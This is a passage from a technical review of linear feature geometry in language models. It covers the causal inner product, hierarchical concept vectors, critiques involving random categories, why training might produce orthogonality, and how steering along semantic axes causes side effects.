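where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of all the token vectors. It is the ordinary dot product after whitening, the step that independent component analysis applies to activations. The assumption still leaves d numbers free, one for each dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so.

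Suppose a vocabulary contains only "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Let the readout for gender be v₁ = (1, −0.577) and the readout for language be v₂ = (0, 1.155), which are 120 degrees apart. Let the four token vectors be ±v₁ ± v₂. Their covariance matrix has the rows (1, −0.577) and (−0.577, 1.667), and its inverse has the rows (1.25, 0.433) and (0.433, 0.75). Using this inverse in the formula makes the inner product of v₁ and v₂ zero.

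Multiplying v₁ by the inverse covariance gives w₁ = (1, 0). Adding w₁ to the context vector changes gender without changing language. Park and colleagues prove that a causal inner product always converts readout directions into feature directions in this way if there are enough separable concepts.

They tested the formula on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, gender and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between matched words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words did. Most pairs of concepts had inner products near zero under the new formula, but verb forms overlapped with one another, as did language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish, perhaps because those two languages have similar rules for capital letters.

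The inner product was chosen to produce these right angles, so they do not show how the network arranges its features. The experiment tests whether a covariance matrix computed without concept labels produces right angles between the labelled concepts.

The editing results are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on the coordinates. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding enough of the gender direction made "queen" the most likely word and pushed "king" out of the top five. In a related test, adding the same direction raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but hardly changed the odds of "King" over "king".

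Later work, such as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), starts from these coordinates. But the method needs pairs of single tokens that differ in one concept. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that "king" and "queen" could equally represent a change from words starting with k to words starting with q, or neighbouring playing cards. Averaging over many pairs helps with this ambiguity, but not with concepts that have no suitable pairs.

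### Parents and children

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) represents such a concept by a vector with a definite length. After whitening, the vector for "animal" should have the same dot product with every animal word and zero with other words.

This leads to the prediction that, in a hierarchy, the difference between a child's vector and its parent's vector should be orthogonal to the parent's vector. Let a be the vector for "animal" and m the vector for "mammal". Every mammal is an animal, so m should have the same dot product with a as a has with itself, which gives (m − a)·a = 0. For example, if a is (1, 0) and m is (1, 1), the difference is (0, 1). The difference between two children, such as "mammal" and "bird", should also be orthogonal to the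 parent.

The theorem doesn't require parent and child to be orthogonal to each other. In this example they are 45 degrees apart, the same angle that feature absorption produced between SAE latents. A 45-degree angle between an "animal" latent and a "mammal" latent could therefore mean that the "mammal" latent has absorbed the "animal" latent, or that it represents everything that makes something a mammal, including being an animal.

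Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma and LLaMA-3 models, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The estimated vectors fitted the predicted geometry.

### Random concepts pass the same tests

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this geometry would appear almost regardless of what a model had learned. They ran the original code on other word lists. Emotion words gave the same right angles as animal words, and "joy" was roughly orthogonal to "sadness" rather than opposite to it. Nonsense categories, each made of about 100 random objects, also gave right angles. The animal categories still gave right angles when random vectors replaced the model's trained token vectors.

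High dimension partly explains the near-zero cosines. Two random directions in the Gemma model's 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of only 0.022. But high dimension alone can't explain the parent–child result, because if a and m were unrelated random vectors of equal length, m − a would have a cosine of −0.71 with a, far from zero.

The rest of the explanation is that the child category's words also belong to the parent category. Suppose whitening has made the token vectors orthogonal to one another and of length one. Take any N words as the parent and any n of those words as the child, and represent each category by the average of its token vectors. The dot product of the parent with itself is 1/N, and the dot product of the child with the parent is n × (1/n) × (1/N), which is also 1/N. The difference between child and parent is therefore exactly orthogonal to the parent, whatever the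 words mean.

Whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal only if there are no more tokens than dimensions. Real vocabularies are much larger than that, so the result holds only approximately for them. Comparing with a random parent doesn't support the original claim either because, as Lee and colleagues note, the comparison mostly reflects the trivial fact that the random vector has a nonzero length.

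The right angles are therefore very weak evidence that a model represents a hierarchy or keeps two concepts separate. The objection doesn't affect the editing experiments, because a random direction wouldn't reliably turn "king" into "queen". Pairs of concepts that are not orthogonal could also still provide evidence.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *When Language Representations Interact*. They accept that whitening alone can make most directions nearly orthogonal, so they examine which pairs deviate. They study 28 contrasts between languages, such as English–French, drawn from four Germanic and four Romance languages. In Qwen3-4B, most pairs of contrasts that shared no language were nearly orthogonal, and the remaining overlaps tended to follow known relationships between the languages. They also analysed Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

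Contrasts that share a language overlap automatically. If English, French and German had orthogonal vectors of equal length, the contrasts English–French and English–German would have a cosine of 0.5. Overlap between contrasts with no language in common is better evidence of relatedness, although some of the larger overlaps involved languages the model represented poorly. Marinov and colleagues also found that languages within a family form a simplex, but so do random categories. When they added language directions to the context vectors, token scores shifted for many concepts, but this gave only limited control over the generated text.

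### Why training might make ordinary angles meaningful

In LLaMA-2, the token differences for unrelated concepts tend to be nearly orthogonal even without whitening. If the loss doesn't single out an inner product, their ordinary cosines could have been arbitrary. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, 2024) suggest that gradient descent causes the near-orthogonality.

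In a simplified model of language, every token corresponds to a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context determines some of them. If the context establishes that a ruler is female, the probability of "king" should be zero. A softmax probability can approach zero only if the gap between that token's score and another token's score grows without limit, so these ruled-out tokens come to dominate training.

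Let u be the difference between two token vectors and v the difference between the matching context vectors, and suppose the loss is exp(−u·v). A step of gradient descent adds a multiple of v to u and a multiple of u to v, so the two vectors move closer to parallel. A concept's readout direction, u, therefore aligns with its feature direction, v. This alignment depends on the coordinates, because gradient descent would follow a different path if they were stretched. Jiang and colleagues prove the alignment for a simplified part of the training problem, starting from orthogonal vectors of equal length.

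If gender and tense are unrelated, learning the tense shouldn't change the odds of "he" against "she". The change in the context vector that represents tense must therefore be orthogonal to the token difference for gender, in any coordinates. If that change is also parallel to the token difference for tense, the token differences for gender and tense are orthogonal under the ordinary dot product.

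In simulations with three to seven concepts and the same number of dimensions, the average cosine between readout and feature directions was between 0.97 and 0.99. Concepts tended to become nearly orthogonal even when they were statistically dependent, as long as there were enough dimensions. Near-orthogonality in these networks is therefore not evidence that two concepts are unrelated.

The match was looser in LLaMA-2-7B, with cosines well below those in the simulations. Still, the direction separating French from Spanish contexts was more similar to the token direction for the same two languages than to those for most other concepts. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions can fail in real models, for instance because a token doesn't reveal the value of every concept. Lee and colleagues add that this theory and the causal inner product apply only to the last layer, so neither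 justifies claims about the middle layers, where researchers often train SAEs and steer models.

### Steering along one axis and measuring another

Changing the coordinates can alter the cosine between two directions without changing how adding either direction to the model's activations affects its answers. If cosines in the ordinary coordinates predict the side effects of such edits, those coordinates reflect something about how the model uses its features.

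*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) tested this on token embeddings, the vectors that enter a model's first layer. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) repeated the work in the middle layers. Both used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, with an average of 24 ratings for each word on each scale.

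To find the model's version of a scale, the researchers took ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible", and averaged the differences between their vectors. They called the result a semantic axis. The position of a word such as "army" on an axis is the projection of its vector onto that axis.

| | Kozlowski and colleagues (2025) | Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) |
|---|---|---|
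| Vectors | Token embeddings | Residual stream, 30% of the way through the smaller Llama model and 50% through the larger |
| Main models | Gemma 3 with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters | Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B |
| Further models | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion parameters | Qwen3 1.7B and 32B |
| Words and scales | 301 words, 28 scales | 360 words, 32 scales |
| Correlation between word positions and human ratings | 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale | From just over 0.3 to more than 0.8 |
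| Variance of word positions in the first three principal components | 40–55% | More than 70% |
| Size of the edit | 35% of the token vector's length | 33% of the activation's length |

In the embeddings of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, many pairs of axes were much further from orthogonal than random directions would be. Their cosines were between 0.1 and 0.3, while random directions would typically have cosines of 0.03 or less. Many other pairs had cosines below 0.05. The cosines also followed human associations. Pairs of scales with higher correlations in the survey tended to have higher cosines, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.76, so one accounts for about 58% of the variation in the other.

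Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same pattern in the middle layers. Three principal components explained more than 45% of the variance of the 32 axes in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model. They would have explained 9.4% if the axes had all been orthogonal and equally long. Psychologists have long found that three components, roughly good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive, also capture much of the variation in human ratings. The models' three components spanned a similar space to those from the survey, although only the first closely matched its human counterpart individually.

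In the steering test, the researchers asked a model which of two opposites, such as "soft" and "hard", it associated more with a word. They then pushed the word's vector along a different axis and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. For example, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" could make the model more likely to call it soft. In the 2026 study, they edited only the positions where the word appeared, not the position that produced the answer, so the edit had to work by changing how the model represented the word.

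Side effects grew with the cosine between the two axes in both studies. In the smallest Gemma model, the most closely aligned pairs had average side effects of about 10 percentage points. The effects were smaller in the two larger Gemma models but followed the same pattern. Kozlowski and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for all of these relations, but p-values don't measure how strong a relation is. With several hundred pairs of axes, a correlation below 0.2 could produce a p-value that low, and pairs that share an axis are not independent observations.

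Kozlowski and Boutyline say that the cosine strongly predicts both the direction and size of the side effects in the two Llama models. Side effects were much weaker in the 70B model, but the intended effects were also weaker, by a factor of roughly ten. They conclude that the larger model resists steering in general, not that it keeps its features more separate.

If two axes have a cosine of 0.3, pushing an activation along the first by 33% of its length also moves it along the second by about 10% of its length, so some side effects are expected. The model's answers might still not respond to that movement, since its later layers could read the second property along a different direction. They do respond, which is the best evidence here that ordinary angles matter to the model's computation.

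It is weaker evidence that the features themselves overlap. Pairs such as "gentle" and "harsh" could help define the soft–hard axis, but they also differ in kindness. An axis built from them would include some of the kindness feature even if the network stored softness and kindness at right angles, just as a difference of means picks up any feature correlated with the label. The model may also have learned that soft things are usually kind, and its later layers could then infer one from the other whatever the angle between the two features.

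One could test the second possibility by removing the part of the soft–hard axis that lies along kind–cruel and steering with the rest. If the model still rated words as kinder, the overlap between the two axes couldn't be the whole cause. This test wouldn't distinguish a mixed axis from two overlapping features. Telling those apart would require word pairs that differ in softness but not in kindness.

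Kozlowski and colleagues also whitened the embeddings, using the whitening step from the causal inner product. This lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. They interpret the overlap that whitening removed as real information about meaning, and warn that forcing features to be orthogonal may distort them.

This conflicts less with the causal inner product than it seems. A thing can be soft and cruel, or hard and kind, so softness and kindness are causally separable even though people associate them. Whitening is useful for changing softness alone. Similarly, lowering the overlap in a dictionary and fine-tuning the model around it made swaps of first names more successful. Ordinary cosines are more useful for predicting what else an edit will change.

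### Right angles and independence

Two readings can be statistically dependent even when the cosine between their directions is near zero. Teneggi and Sulam (2024) prove this in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, which develops tests of which concepts matter to an image classifier. They show that a linear classifier's output can still depend statistically on a concept whose direction is orthogonal to the classifier's weights.

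Readings along orthogonal directions can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Suppose activations are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions. The first two coordinates are readings along orthogonal directions, and they are uncorrelated. But the squares of the three coordinates must add up to 1, so if the first coordinate is 0.9, the second can only be between −0.44 and 0.44, whereas if the first is 0, the second can be anything from −1 to 1. Normalisation also puts a transformer's activations on a sphere, but with thousands of dimensions this constraint has very little effect on any two coordinates. Dependence between features in the text is likely to matter much more.

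Independent readings don't require orthogonal directions either. The exact readout directions in the 60-degree example are 120 degrees apart, but their readings are independent if the feature values are. Teneggi and Sulam construct a similar example for activations of length one. Their example needs at least three dimensions, because a third coordinate has to adjust to keep the length at one while the two readings vary separately.

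Normally distributed activations are an exception. *CausalAdv* (2021), a paper on making classifiers robust to attack, proves that linear readings of such activations along directions v and v′ are independent if the directions are orthogonal under an inner product weighted by the covariance matrix Σ, meaning that vᵀΣv′ = 0. This quantity is the covariance between the two readings, and unlike the ordinary dot product of v and v′, it is the same in any coordinates. But sparse features are far from normally distributed, so for them a value of zero means only that the readings are uncorrelated.

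Orthogonality also does not guarantee causal independence. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) finds that directions that are orthogonal at one layer can still affect each other in later layers.
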